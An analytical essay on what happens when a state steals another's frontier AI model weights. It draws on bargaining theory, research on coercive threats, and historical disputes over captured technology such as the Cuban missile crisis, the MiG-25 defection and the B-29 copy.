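Under Powell's general rule, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from peace, which is roughly what a war would destroy. In Powell's own version, war destroys a fraction of the prize. If that fraction is a fifth, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points for bargaining between patient states to fail. If it is half or more, no shift is large enough. Whether a given theft leads to war also depends partly on who would have the stronger bargaining position in later negotiations, which is hard to know in advance.

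Letting the thief keep the model is also like giving up strategic territory, because the concession makes the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Fearon showed in later work, which Powell builds on, that states can avoid war over such concessions if they can make them in steps that each change the balance of power only slightly. A frontier model is hard to concede this way, since a thief either has a working copy or does not.

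### What a war would have to achieve

The most important assumption in both models is that winning a war now stops the shift in power. The winner takes the prize and never has to worry about the loser again. That reasonably describes total conquest, but a victim of AI theft would more likely consider strikes on data centres, and the system it would be trying to destroy fits on a rack of disks.

The result is sensitive to this assumption. Suppose a victim that wins the war but misses a hidden copy ends up no better off than under the best peaceful deal, worth 4.6. In the first row of the table, fighting would then be worthwhile only if the victim were at least 63% sure that victory would eliminate every copy. A victim that learned of the theft weeks or months later would struggle to be that confident.

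Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raised a related objection to these theories. If states fight because they cannot trust each other's promises, the theory should also explain how fighting solves that problem and lets them stop. The standard models do so only by letting war eliminate one side. Neither the United States nor China could eliminate the other without intolerable losses, so any war between them over a stolen AI model would have to end in another bargain. The thief's engineers would still be alive, and the thief might still have a hidden copy.

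The models also assume that the shift is certain and that both governments know its size. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) drops the assumption of certainty. It models a new military technology that one state has and another may acquire in any period through research or espionage. In the model, war is more likely when the shift would be large, probable and lasting. If the technology makes little difference, or the rival is unlikely to get it soon, the leading state waits.

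Their condition applies to the worked example if the chance of acquisition is the chance that the thief gets the stolen model working at scale. Suppose the theft would cut the victim's odds from 0.7 to 0.4, and war would cost each side 1. The victim then attacks only if it thinks the thief has more than about a 44% chance of getting the model working at scale in the next period. A thief short of chips or engineers might stay below that figure for some time.

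Bas and Coe found no reason for war once both sides have the technology, because there is no further shift in power to prevent. A preventive attack over a stolen model therefore makes sense only after the theft and before the thief has turned the model into usable power. If the thief is already running thousands of copies when the victim finds out, an attack would come too late to prevent the shift. The victim might still fight over something else, but it would be less likely to win than before the theft.

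The leading state has some reason to wait, since it would rather put off the harm of a war until its rival is close to success. The rival therefore gains by hiding its progress, and it may succeed before the leading state decides to act. Bas and Coe think something like this happened when the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In 1946 President Truman wrote a private note about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, but the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet programme. They argue that this was partly because it expected the Soviets to take much longer than they did. The Soviets first tested a bomb in 1949.

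### How much power a stolen model would shift

The victim should compare the thief's position after the theft with the position it would have reached anyway. The House committees' comparison of Zhipu's open model with Mythos Preview suggests that Chinese models were about five months behind American ones at building cyber exploits. If that gap is typical, a thief who took a newly announced American model would gain about five months. That shift is much smaller than the one in Fearon's model, where the victim's loss is permanent.

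The advantage from a stolen model also shrinks over time. The model does not improve by itself, while the victim keeps training better ones and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Much of that fall comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing, so a thief running last year's model would not benefit from it. After some months, a thief that could only run the stolen model would be little better off than if it had relied on its own developers. If it also lacked compute, it could not make full use of the model while it was ahead.

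This may underestimate the shift for two reasons. The five-month figure covers one kind of task and compares a Chinese model that anyone can download with an American one whose existence was public. Developers also keep stronger models to themselves, and outsiders can't tell how far ahead of the best Chinese models those are. A thief would presumably try to steal one of these stronger models.

The second reason is that the value of a model that speeds up AI research could compound. Developers already use their models to write code and help with experiments. If such a model doubled the pace of research, a rival five months behind would be missing ten months' worth of progress at the old pace, and stealing the model could close a gap twice as large. If each new model sped up work on the next, a five-month lag would represent more and more progress. A thief that could train the stolen model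 further, or use it to design a successor, would keep much of its gain after the original was out of date.

But compounding does not by itself put the thief ahead. The victim has the same model, usually more experience with it, and in the American case more of the best chips. If both used the model equally well, the thief could at most catch up. It could pull ahead only if it were better at turning AI into military or economic strength. Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, raises that possibility in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). China's leaders might be content to let the Americans make the breakthroughs, expecting China to put them to better use. A government with that strategy would make espionage a priority.

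The timing of a theft might matter more than the number of months gained. Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, argues that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke force when they carry a rival across an important military threshold, the clearest example being the acquisition of nuclear weapons. With AI, the equivalent might be a model that can do most AI research by itself, or one that can disable a country's air defences by attacking their software. A gain of five months would matter much more just before such a threshold than at other times. But crossing an AI threshold might not be visible in the way a nuclear test is, and experts would probably disagree about whether it had happened.

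A stolen model could also make peace less stable by giving an advantage to whichever side attacked first. If both states held a model that could find and exploit flaws in military networks, the first to use it might cripple the other's response. According to Fearon's 1995 article, no peace is stable if striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. If war cost each side a tenth of the prize, a gain of more than 20 percentage points would be enough. Fearon doubts that this has ever caused a war on its own, and thinks such advantages mainly worsen other disputes by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would keep.

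### Why nuclear weapons limit the shift

Thirty years after that article, Fearon wrote a chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the balance between nuclear powers. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, but Fearon uses the term loosely to cover everything from current systems to superintelligence. Fearon argues that even with AGI, a rich and technically advanced country still could not safely invade a state with well-protected nuclear weapons, because that state could destroy the invader's cities even after losing on the battlefield. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion.

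To escape this, a state with AGI would need either to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or to build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. The rival could add decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack might disable those systems, but probably only temporarily.

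A missile defence would have similar problems, because the rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably or deliver bombs by other means, such as underwater drones or smuggling. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds on a large scale, but considers that fanciful. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, likewise expects that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

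If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons weaken the case for preventive war in two ways. The victim has less to fear from the theft, because the thief could not use the model to conquer it or to extort concessions on its most vital interests. Attacking a nuclear-armed thief would also be extremely dangerous. The loss of 8 in the table is modest, less than the value of the prize. If the victim would lose 100 in a nuclear war and 1 in an attack that stayed conventional, a risk of about 5% that the attack would lead to nuclear war would be enough to make attacking a bad choice. A thief without nuclear weapons would not have this protection.

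The argument does not cover everything that states fight over. Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more about the issue has the advantage. A government's survival is worth a very high bid, but smaller stakes may not be, and AI could shift the balance in conflicts over them. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI well might be able to seize marginal territory, and gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan that used better targeting to disable American forces early on. An advantage in disabling an enemy's military networks could also make conventional attacks much more effective in the short run.

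Even these gains would take time. A new idea for using drones becomes a military capability only after factories have built the drones and soldiers have trained with them. The victim could use some of that time to respond, and Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defence once both sides have it. So even over Taiwan, a theft would probably give the victim's government more reason to disperse its forces and fix its networks than to start a war. Fearon thinks the main danger of AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups build biological or chemical weapons, and a war between states would do little to prevent that.

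### What leaders would have to believe

The most direct study of the problem comes from two RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They considered three scenarios in which a race for AGI might lead to preventive war. RAND later published a final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Four variables determine the pressure to attack, as Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes them:

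- the character of the expected shift in power
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival, or coercion by it, is inevitable.

Burdette and Demelash concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to their study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to come quickly and the first state with AGI to keep its lead. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

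The risk of a preventive war seems lower over stolen weights than over a rival's own AGI project, even though the theft threatens a monopoly that the victim already has. A rival's project depends on a few very large buildings that can be attacked. After a theft, the thief has the file by the time the victim acts, so the second variable counts heavily against an attack. The study recommends spreading AI development across hardened, redundant data centres so that an attack on any of them achieves less. A thief can get some of the same protection with little effort by copying the file.

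The fourth variable may matter most in a crisis. A government that already expected a war over Taiwan might see the theft as a reason to fight it sooner, and might care little whether the strikes destroyed every copy. It would have more reason to accept the loss if it expected to coexist with its rival for decades.

All this assumes that leaders judge the shift correctly, and several of Fearon's fellow contributors doubt that they would. Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, regardless of what the technology can do. The collection's editors apply this point to disarming strikes, which are Fearon's own subject. They say that even if such a strike is technically unrealistic, a government might attack first if it feared its rival was close to being able to carry one out. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, gives a similar warning.

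This is a serious reply to Fearon, but it also gives a reason to doubt that a theft would lead to war. Even the leaders who most fear a stolen model would have to believe that attacking a nuclear power is safe enough, and the danger of nuclear war is much easier to grasp than the danger of an AI model. Mueller notes that war requires a motive to attack and a failure of deterrence. A frightened government would have the motive, but it would still have to decide that fighting was less risky than not fighting.

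RAND's game models are less informative about theft. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is each country's better choice whatever the other does, so both choose it. The possibility of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. However, when Root adds shared dangers such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to others, cooperation against proliferation becomes possible. This result has some bearing on theft because a stolen model may be stolen again, and a victim and a thief that both feared terrorists getting a copy would share an interest in preventing that. A separate RAND model treats the decision to speed up AGI development as a trade-off between the advantage of being first and the risks of haste.

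The theory in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) may fit a theft best. Fearon and Powell treat a shift in power as something that happens to the two states, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investments. If a rival can see the investment in time, the threat of preventive war usually deters it, and peace holds. If the rival cannot see it, a state may be tempted to present the shift as a fait accompli, which the rival must either accept or answer by escalating. Governments that know this may attack without conclusive evidence that the other side is arming.

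Stealing weights is an extreme form of hidden investment. A new data centre shows up in satellite images long before it opens, but a thief can copy a model without the victim noticing. The victim therefore cannot rely on a threat of war to stop a theft in progress. It can threaten to punish a theft it discovers, which may deter a cautious thief but is unlikely to deter one that expects to go unnoticed.

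The uncertainty also means a government could go to war over a theft that never happened. Weight theft and distillation can produce models that behave alike, and a rival's sudden progress might come from its own research. The 2003 invasion of Iraq showed that a powerful state can fight a war over weapons its enemy does not have. A government accused of stealing a model would find it as hard as Iraq did to prove its innocence, because inspectors who found no copy in one data centre could not rule out a copy in another.

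## Why it is hard to force a state to give something up

A government that decides not to attack the state that stole its AI model can still threaten an attack, or some milder punishment, unless the thief deletes the model. If the threat works, it does far less harm than a war. But threats meant to make a state give up something it already holds fail more often than they succeed, even when the state making them is much stronger.

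### Deterrence and compellence

The American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from acting, and compellence is a threat meant to make someone act or undo what they have done. "Do not steal our model" is a deterrent threat. A rival can comply by doing nothing, without revealing whether it had planned a theft. "Delete the model you stole" is compellent, because the thief has to do something it would rather not do and may have to admit the theft in the process.

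Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence, and *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects their explanations. Schelling argued that a state making a compellent threat has to make the first move. A country trying to deter an invasion can put troops on the border and leave the invader to decide whether to start a war, but one that wants a stolen model deleted has to start the fight itself if the thief ignores its demand, and the thief may doubt that it will. Other scholars point to the humiliation of giving in, or to the fear that one concession will invite more demands. Psychologists add that people mind losing what they have more than failing to gain it. If leaders are the same, a government might fight harder to keep a stolen model than to get one.

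The two sides may disagree about which of them is trying to change the situation. In the 1950s the United States saw its threats against China as deterrent because they protected Taiwan, but Beijing could see them as attempts to force it to accept the division of its country. Sechser decides such cases by who physically holds what when the threat is made. The victim of a theft is therefore trying to change the situation, however just its claim. If the thief threatened to retaliate against any attack on its data centres, it would be making a deterrent threat, which is easier to believe than a threat meant to force a change.

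### The parts of an ultimatum

An ultimatum combines a demand, a deadline, a threat and an assurance, which is the promise that compliance will end the punishment. After a theft, a government might tell the thief to delete every copy of the model within ten days or lose its largest data centres to air strikes, and promise to spare them if it complied.

It could also demand something other than deletion.

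| Demand | What the thief would give up | What the victim could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every copy | The model and all its future uses | Very little without inspections |
| Stop using the model | Its benefits for now, though it could start again | Perhaps an end to operations that seemed to rely on it |
| Admit inspectors | Secrecy about its data centres and its own AI research | Whether the inspectors get in, and where they may go |
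| Pay compensation | Money | The payment |
| Share control | The freedom to use the model as it likes | How the thief uses the copies it has declared |

Only complete deletion would restore the victim's exclusive possession of the model, but it is the hardest of these remedies to check. Compensation is the easiest to check and might suit a theft that mainly hurt a company's profits, but the thief would keep the model. Paying would not necessarily require the thief to confess. The United States, for example, paid compensation for the Iranian airliner it shot down in 1988 without admitting liability.

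Under shared control, the thief might agree to run the model only in a data centre that both governments could monitor. It would lose less than by deleting the model, so it should be more willing to agree, but it would probably want similar limits on the victim's copy.

The victim could instead make narrower demands about future conduct, such as that the thief not use the model to attack power grids or pass it to anyone else. Threats backing these demands would be deterrent, and the thief could comply by doing nothing, while still denying that it had the model. Such demands would not restore the victim's lead, but they address some of the worst things the thief could do with the model and seem much more likely to work than a demand for deletion.

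Schelling thought that a compellent threat needs a deadline, since the target can otherwise put off complying forever. According to Sechser, though, governments rarely set an explicit one, because they want to keep their options open. Choosing a deadline would be particularly hard for a victim of AI theft. A long one would give the thief more time to hide copies, but a thief given only a few hours might be unable to comply, because its agencies and companies would first have to find all their copies. And if the deadline passed and the victim did nothing, its next threat would be less believable.

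### When a thief would comply

Suppose that complying with the demand would cost the thief V, the value of what it has to give up. Let p be the chance that the victim punishes it if it refuses, r the chance that the victim punishes it even if it complies, and D the damage that the punishment would do. If the thief refuses, it keeps V but expects to lose p × D. If it complies, it gives up V and still expects to lose r × D. It therefore complies only if

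V < (p − r) × D.

A threat gives a state reason to comply only to the extent that complying lowers its risk of punishment. If the state that stole the system expects the same treatment whether or not it complies, no amount of damage will persuade it to give the system up.

| V | p | r | D | (p − r) × D | The thief's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 40 | 12 | Complies |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 40 | 8 | Refuses |
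| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40 | 8 | Refuses |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 40 | 8 | Complies |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 400 | 8 | Refuses |

In the first row, the thief is certain that the victim won't attack if the thief complies. In the second, it sees a one-in-ten chance that the victim will attack anyway, which is enough to make it refuse. In the third, the victim has moved bombers into range to make its threat more believable. The thief now thinks an attack is more likely whether or not it complies, and it still refuses. In the fourth, the victim has offered a concession worth 3, which reduces the thief's net loss to 7. The last row might represent a nuclear threat, which the thief hardly believes but which would do ten times as much damage.

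Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the problem in the third row the "assurance dilemma". Steps that make a threat more credible tend to make the promise of restraint less credible. Strong states get what they demand only about a third of the time, and Pauly argues that they often fail because targets expect punishment even if they comply. The book's examples are attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, similarly argue that a state needs a reputation for restraint as well as the power to punish.

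A state that had stolen a model would have several reasons to expect punishment even if it gave the model up. The victim could not be sure that the thief had deleted every copy, and might attack because of that doubt. The victim might also want a war and be looking for an excuse. Austria's leaders hoped that Serbia would reject their ultimatum in July 1914, and some scholars believe that the United States would have invaded Iraq in 2003 whatever Iraq had replied. Some milder punishments are already in place. The United States restricted chip sales to China long before the distillation dispute, so China would have little reason to delete a model to avoid restrictions that it expected to face anyway.

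Some evidence casts doubt on this emphasis on assurance. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' verbal threats and the military mobilisations meant to compel other states since 1970. Its results call into question theories about assurances, reputation and costly signals. The inequality still holds if the thief weighs costs and benefits in this way, but assurances may vary less between crises, or matter less to leaders, than Pauly suggests.

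The rule also leaves out a third choice, in which the thief deletes the copies the victim knows about and secretly keeps another. If the victim could not tell this from full compliance, the thief would face the same risk r either way, so it would always do better to keep a copy, however severe the threat.

### How often threats have worked

Sechser built a dataset to measure how often compellent threats succeed. It contains 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened force if it refused. It excludes threats made during wars. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%. Two studies of deterrent threats made to protect other countries found success rates of 59% and 50%. These figures fit the view that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser treats the comparison as tentative because states choose when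 to make each kind of threat. It is also hard to know when deterrence has worked, since the other side may never have meant to attack.

Stronger states did worse in this dataset. Those that spent more on their military than the target got full compliance 36% of the time, while those that spent less got it 60% of the time. Threats worked in half of cases when accompanied by a mobilisation or another show of force, and in an eighth of cases otherwise. Shows of force would probably have done less well if they mainly convinced targets that an attack was coming anyway. But a state that mobilises probably also cares more about the dispute, so the mobilisation itself may account for only part of the difference.

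In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) used the same dataset to test whether nuclear weapons make threats more effective. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for the military balance, the stakes and other factors. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory or rescuing hostages, and that using them would do enormous diplomatic damage, which is rarely justified unless a state's survival is at risk.

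Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied crises between nuclear-armed states and reached a different conclusion, that the side with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, used 52 pairings of opponents and found that the side with more weapons was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals. In an online debate about the two studies, Kroenig (2013) called Sechser's dataset untested and its results bizarre, since some of them imply that military weakness helps a state coerce others.

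Sechser and Fuhrmann have a good answer to part of this. They cite an analysis of the dataset Kroenig used, International Crisis Behavior, which found that about 85% of its crisis observations contain no coercive threat. For example, the dataset records the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviets. Studies that use the dataset also often count the 1991 Gulf War as a success for coercion, even though Iraq rejected the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight.

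But success rates are a poor measure of leverage in any dataset. In a hypothetical example from a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and each group gets its way half the time. Their success rates are equal, but the strong states gain much more. Larger demands could also explain why strong states seem to do worse in Sechser's data.

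A victim of AI theft has little reason to rely on nuclear threats, whichever side of the scholarly dispute is right. Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt that such threats are credible at all. Even if Kroenig is right that nuclear superiority generally helps, *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* found that it does so only when the two arsenals are similar in size. A state with a far smaller arsenal will usually give way before a crisis begins, so one that does not is probably very determined. The American arsenal is several times larger than the Chinese one, so American superiority might well not help in a crisis between them.

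*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) found only ten clearly nuclear threats since 1945 that were meant to compel another state. Three succeeded: the American threat of further atomic attacks on Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. Downes and Glaser argue that the nuclear balance matters most when the threat comes as a surprise, because a state that enters a crisis expecting one has already considered the other side's weapons and decided that the risk is worthwhile. By this reasoning, a state that expected its theft to go unnoticed may be easier to coerce than one that expected discovery and stole the model anyway.

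### Taking without asking

Because threats work so poorly, states that want something often take it. The political scientist Daniel Altman found that between 1918 and 2016, states seized territory from each other by fait accompli 112 times and gained it through a publicly declared threat only 13 times, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory*. In his new book, Altman finds that since 1945 states have more often seized small areas and then tried to avoid war, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

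These counts include only gains, so they do not show how often attempts of either kind failed or how often the victims of land grabs recovered what they had lost. Still, the theft of an AI model looks much more like one of the 112 land grabs than one of the 13 other gains, because the thief takes something limited and avoids a direct fight.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats includes several demands to reverse a seizure. Argentina refused to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and in both cases the side making the threat went to war and drove them out. North Korea refused to release an American ship, the *Pueblo*, in 1968, and Iran refused to release the American embassy hostages in 1979. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in both disputes, and neither the ship nor the hostages were necessary for the defence of the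 country holding them.

None of these datasets contains a case very close to AI theft. Only 8% of the pairings in Sechser's data are between two major powers. Sechser and Fuhrmann's tables list just seven threats by one nuclear-armed state against another, of which three succeeded. In one, the Soviet Union demanded in 1956 that Britain withdraw its forces from the Suez Canal, but Downes and Glaser think Britain very likely withdrew for other reasons. In the other two, the United States made the Soviet Union give up missiles in Cuba in 1962 and a submarine base there in 1970. Seven cases are far too few to give a useful success rate, but the two Cuban ones show that a nuclear power can be made to reverse a secret military gain.

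### The Cuban missile crisis

In the summer and autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. It hoped to finish the launch sites before the United States discovered them, so that American leaders would have to accept the missiles. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, before all of them were ready. On 22 October President Kennedy demanded "the prompt dismantlement and withdrawal of all offensive weapons in Cuba" and announced a naval blockade to stop further deliveries. Two days later the United States raised its nuclear forces to their second-highest level of alert. It also prepared for air strikes and an invasion.

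President Kennedy set no public deadline. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. That evening the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States needed a commitment by the next day to remove the missiles. According to both men, Robert Kennedy said this was not an ultimatum, but the demand had most of the features of one.

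The Americans also offered substantial concessions. The president promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed the missiles. Robert Kennedy told the ambassador privately that the United States would withdraw its own Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months if the Soviets kept this part of the deal secret. On 28 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the missiles would be removed. The Jupiters left Turkey by the following April, and American officials concealed the trade for more than two decades.

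In the compliance rule, the military preparations raised p, the promise not to invade lowered r, and the removal of the Jupiter missiles reduced Khrushchev's overall loss. The possible damage from a nuclear war was enormous for both sides. Downes and Glaser therefore count the crisis as a partial success for each side, and it would be a mistake to credit the threat alone for the result.

A government trying to get a stolen model deleted would lack several of Kennedy's advantages. The United States could photograph the missiles in Cuba, and it showed the pictures to the UN Security Council after Soviet diplomats denied the missiles were there. Photographs would not reveal a file of weights, and the victim might be unable to publish its best evidence.

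Kennedy also had a realistic alternative to persuasion. The missiles were at known sites close to Florida, far from the main Soviet forces, and the United States could have bombed them or invaded the island. An attack might have missed some missiles, but the Soviets could not have made more overnight. The blockade limited how much worse the problem could get during negotiations. A victim of AI theft could restrict the thief's supply of new chips, but it could not stop the thief from copying the stolen system to another building.

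Complying was also easier for Khrushchev than it would be for a state that had to delete a stolen model, because that state would lose the model itself. The Soviet Union took its missiles home and lost only a good location for them, and it could say that the American promise had achieved the Soviet aim of protecting Cuba.

The secret concession is the easiest part of the Cuban settlement for a victim of AI theft to copy. The victim might, for example, withdraw some weapons stationed near the thief or drop a planned arms sale. Secrecy would let its leaders avoid being accused of rewarding theft. Easing chip controls would be harder to hide, because the companies that buy and sell the chips would know.

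The most important difference is how the two sides confirmed that the missiles were gone. Fidel Castro refused to let UN inspectors into Cuba, so the Soviets loaded the missiles on the open decks of their ships, and crews pulled back the covers so that American ships and aircraft could count them. The Americans counted 42, the number the Soviets had declared. Kennedy lifted the blockade on 20 November, after Khrushchev had also agreed to remove a group of bombers.

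Even this count was incomplete. The Soviets had also brought about a hundred nuclear warheads for shorter-range weapons, which American intelligence had not detected. They considered leaving the warheads with the Cubans, then decided to ship them home. The United States did not learn how many there had been until about thirty years later. It had relied on the Soviets to remove weapons it did not know about. A government demanding the deletion of a stolen model would likewise have to rely on the thief to delete every copy the government had not found.

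## Past disputes over captured and copied technology

Governments have quarrelled over captured aircraft, ships and secret designs for decades, and many of the official papers are now public. These papers tentatively suggest that owners often recover objects and people but not knowledge, since a state can return an aircraft and still know how it works. Eight cases since 1944 mostly fit this pattern, although in three of them the owner did not recover the object either. None of the eight disputes led to war.

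### Objects that came back

On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet air force pilot, landed a MiG-25 at Hakodate in northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. The MiG-25 was the most advanced Soviet fighter, and no Western expert had examined one closely. The Soviet Union demanded the aircraft and the pilot at once and warned Japan against "following any suggestion or influence from an external power", according to *MiG-25 Pilot Defects* (1976). Japan let Belenko leave for the United States three days later. Japan promised to return the fighter eventually, but said it needed it as evidence because Belenko had violated Japanese airspace.

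Some Japanese officials had wanted to return the plane immediately, and Washington was "astonished and furious", the American diplomat Nicholas Platt recalled in ADST's *A Very Japanese Arrangement to Dismantle a Soviet MIG-25* (2018), an extract from an oral history. Following a plan devised by one of its officials, the Japanese foreign ministry falsely told the Soviets that the landing gear was damaged, so nobody could fly the plane home and a contractor would have to take it apart. The US Air Force did this work as the contractor.

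The Americans kept their role quiet. Papers at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library include a draft letter telling the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that President Ford could not comment on matters between Japan and the Soviet Union. That same week, the American embassy in Tokyo was pressing Japan to let American experts examine the aircraft without delay.

An American transport plane took the MiG to Hyakuri air base, where Japanese and American teams worked on it round the clock, according to documents in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* files. They found that the airframe was mostly steel instead of titanium and that the electronics used vacuum tubes. American reports from that October, which presumably drew on Belenko's debriefing, also described how Soviet pilots planned to intercept American spy planes. Soviet designers had built the fighter to catch a high-flying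 bomber that the United States later cancelled, and its radar could not track aircraft flying close to the ground. American planners were relieved, according to The National Interest's *A Russian Pilot Defected with a MiG-25 Foxbat Fighter Jet*.

The Soviet Union made non-military threats to try to speed up the plane's return. In late September its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met his Japanese counterpart, Zentaro Kosaka, at the United Nations and threatened a "competition of pressures". By then Soviet patrols had reportedly seized six Japanese fishing boats. According to a cable in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *MIG-25 Incident (4)* folder, Kosaka told the American secretary of state the day after the meeting that he expected the Soviet Union to seize more boats, suspend talks and publicly postpone a long-planned visit by its leaders, whether or not Japan returned the plane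 promptly. That expectation gave Japan little reason to hurry, which is the assurance problem described in the previous section.

Japan sent the MiG back by sea, in crates, in November, about ten weeks after it landed. The Soviet Union demanded $10 million for damage to the aircraft, and Japan billed the Soviets $40,000 for shipping and airfield repairs. Neither is known to have paid. The Soviet Union then gave this type of fighter a new radar, which made some of what the Americans had learned out of date.

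On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3, an aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan Island. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), which advises the US Congress, the two governments disagreed about who had caused the collision, whether the United States should apologise and whether China had a right to inspect the plane.

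President George W. Bush demanded that China return the crew and hand back the aircraft without tampering with it, but he did not threaten force. China released the crew after the American ambassador delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane's landing without permission. Each government could describe the letter to its own public as it liked. China would not let the Americans repair the plane and fly it out, so contractors took it apart and a chartered Russian cargo plane carried the pieces away in early July. China asked for $1 million for its costs and rejected an American offer of about $34,000.

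The crew had tried to destroy the secret equipment and papers on board but ran out of time, and China had three months to study whatever was left. Jan van Tol, a retired navy captain, later told The Intercept that the pilot had an obligation to protect the plane's secrets better, perhaps by flying on to Vietnam.

China returned an American underwater drone much faster. On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked it up about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines as an American survey ship was about to retrieve it. The Pentagon called the seizure unlawful and demanded the drone back immediately. China agreed two days later but complained that the United States was "hyping up" the incident, as Fortune's *China to Return Seized U.S. Drone* (2016) reported. An American destroyer collected the drone on 20 December, close to where China had seized it, according to DW's *China returns US sea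 drone* (2016).

China gave up very little by returning the drone. *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (Cook, 2016) described it as an unclassified glider of a type used around the world to measure things like salinity and water temperature. If China took it to protest American surveys in the area, it had made its point within a day. Donald Trump, then president-elect, even said that China should keep it.

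### Objects the other side kept

In 1944, three American B-29 bombers landed intact in the Soviet Union after raids on Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed there. The Soviet Union was an American ally against Germany but neutral in the war with Japan. A neutral country is supposed to hold aircraft that land on its territory during a war, so the Soviets had a legal reason to keep the bombers. They also badly wanted them, because the B-29 was the most advanced bomber in the world and the United States had repeatedly refused to supply any. American officials had noticed when the Soviets slipped the B-29 into a long list of aircraft requests in 1943.

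The United States put strong diplomatic pressure on Moscow to release the almost 300 American airmen who ended up in Soviet hands during the war. The Soviets moved them to Central Asia and staged several "escapes" into Iran to avoid provoking Japan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). Washington made much less effort to recover the aircraft. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* says that there was "no concerted diplomatic effort" to do so, because good relations with Moscow mattered more. Other accounts say that the United States did ask for them and the Soviets refused. Whether or not it asked, the United States made no serious threat, and it told the returning airmen to keep quiet.

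In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the American B-29 bomber. The Soviet Union held three B-29s and could claim to be holding them as a neutral until it declared war on Japan in August. By then its engineers had started taking one apart. They kept the second as a reference and flew the third. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and more than 900 factories and institutes worked on the project.

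The resulting Tu-4 was not an exact copy. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium to American thicknesses, so the engineers adjusted the skin panel by panel. They used Soviet engines and guns, and sent agents to buy tyres on the Western war surplus market. Even so, the aircraft weighed only about 1% more than the original.

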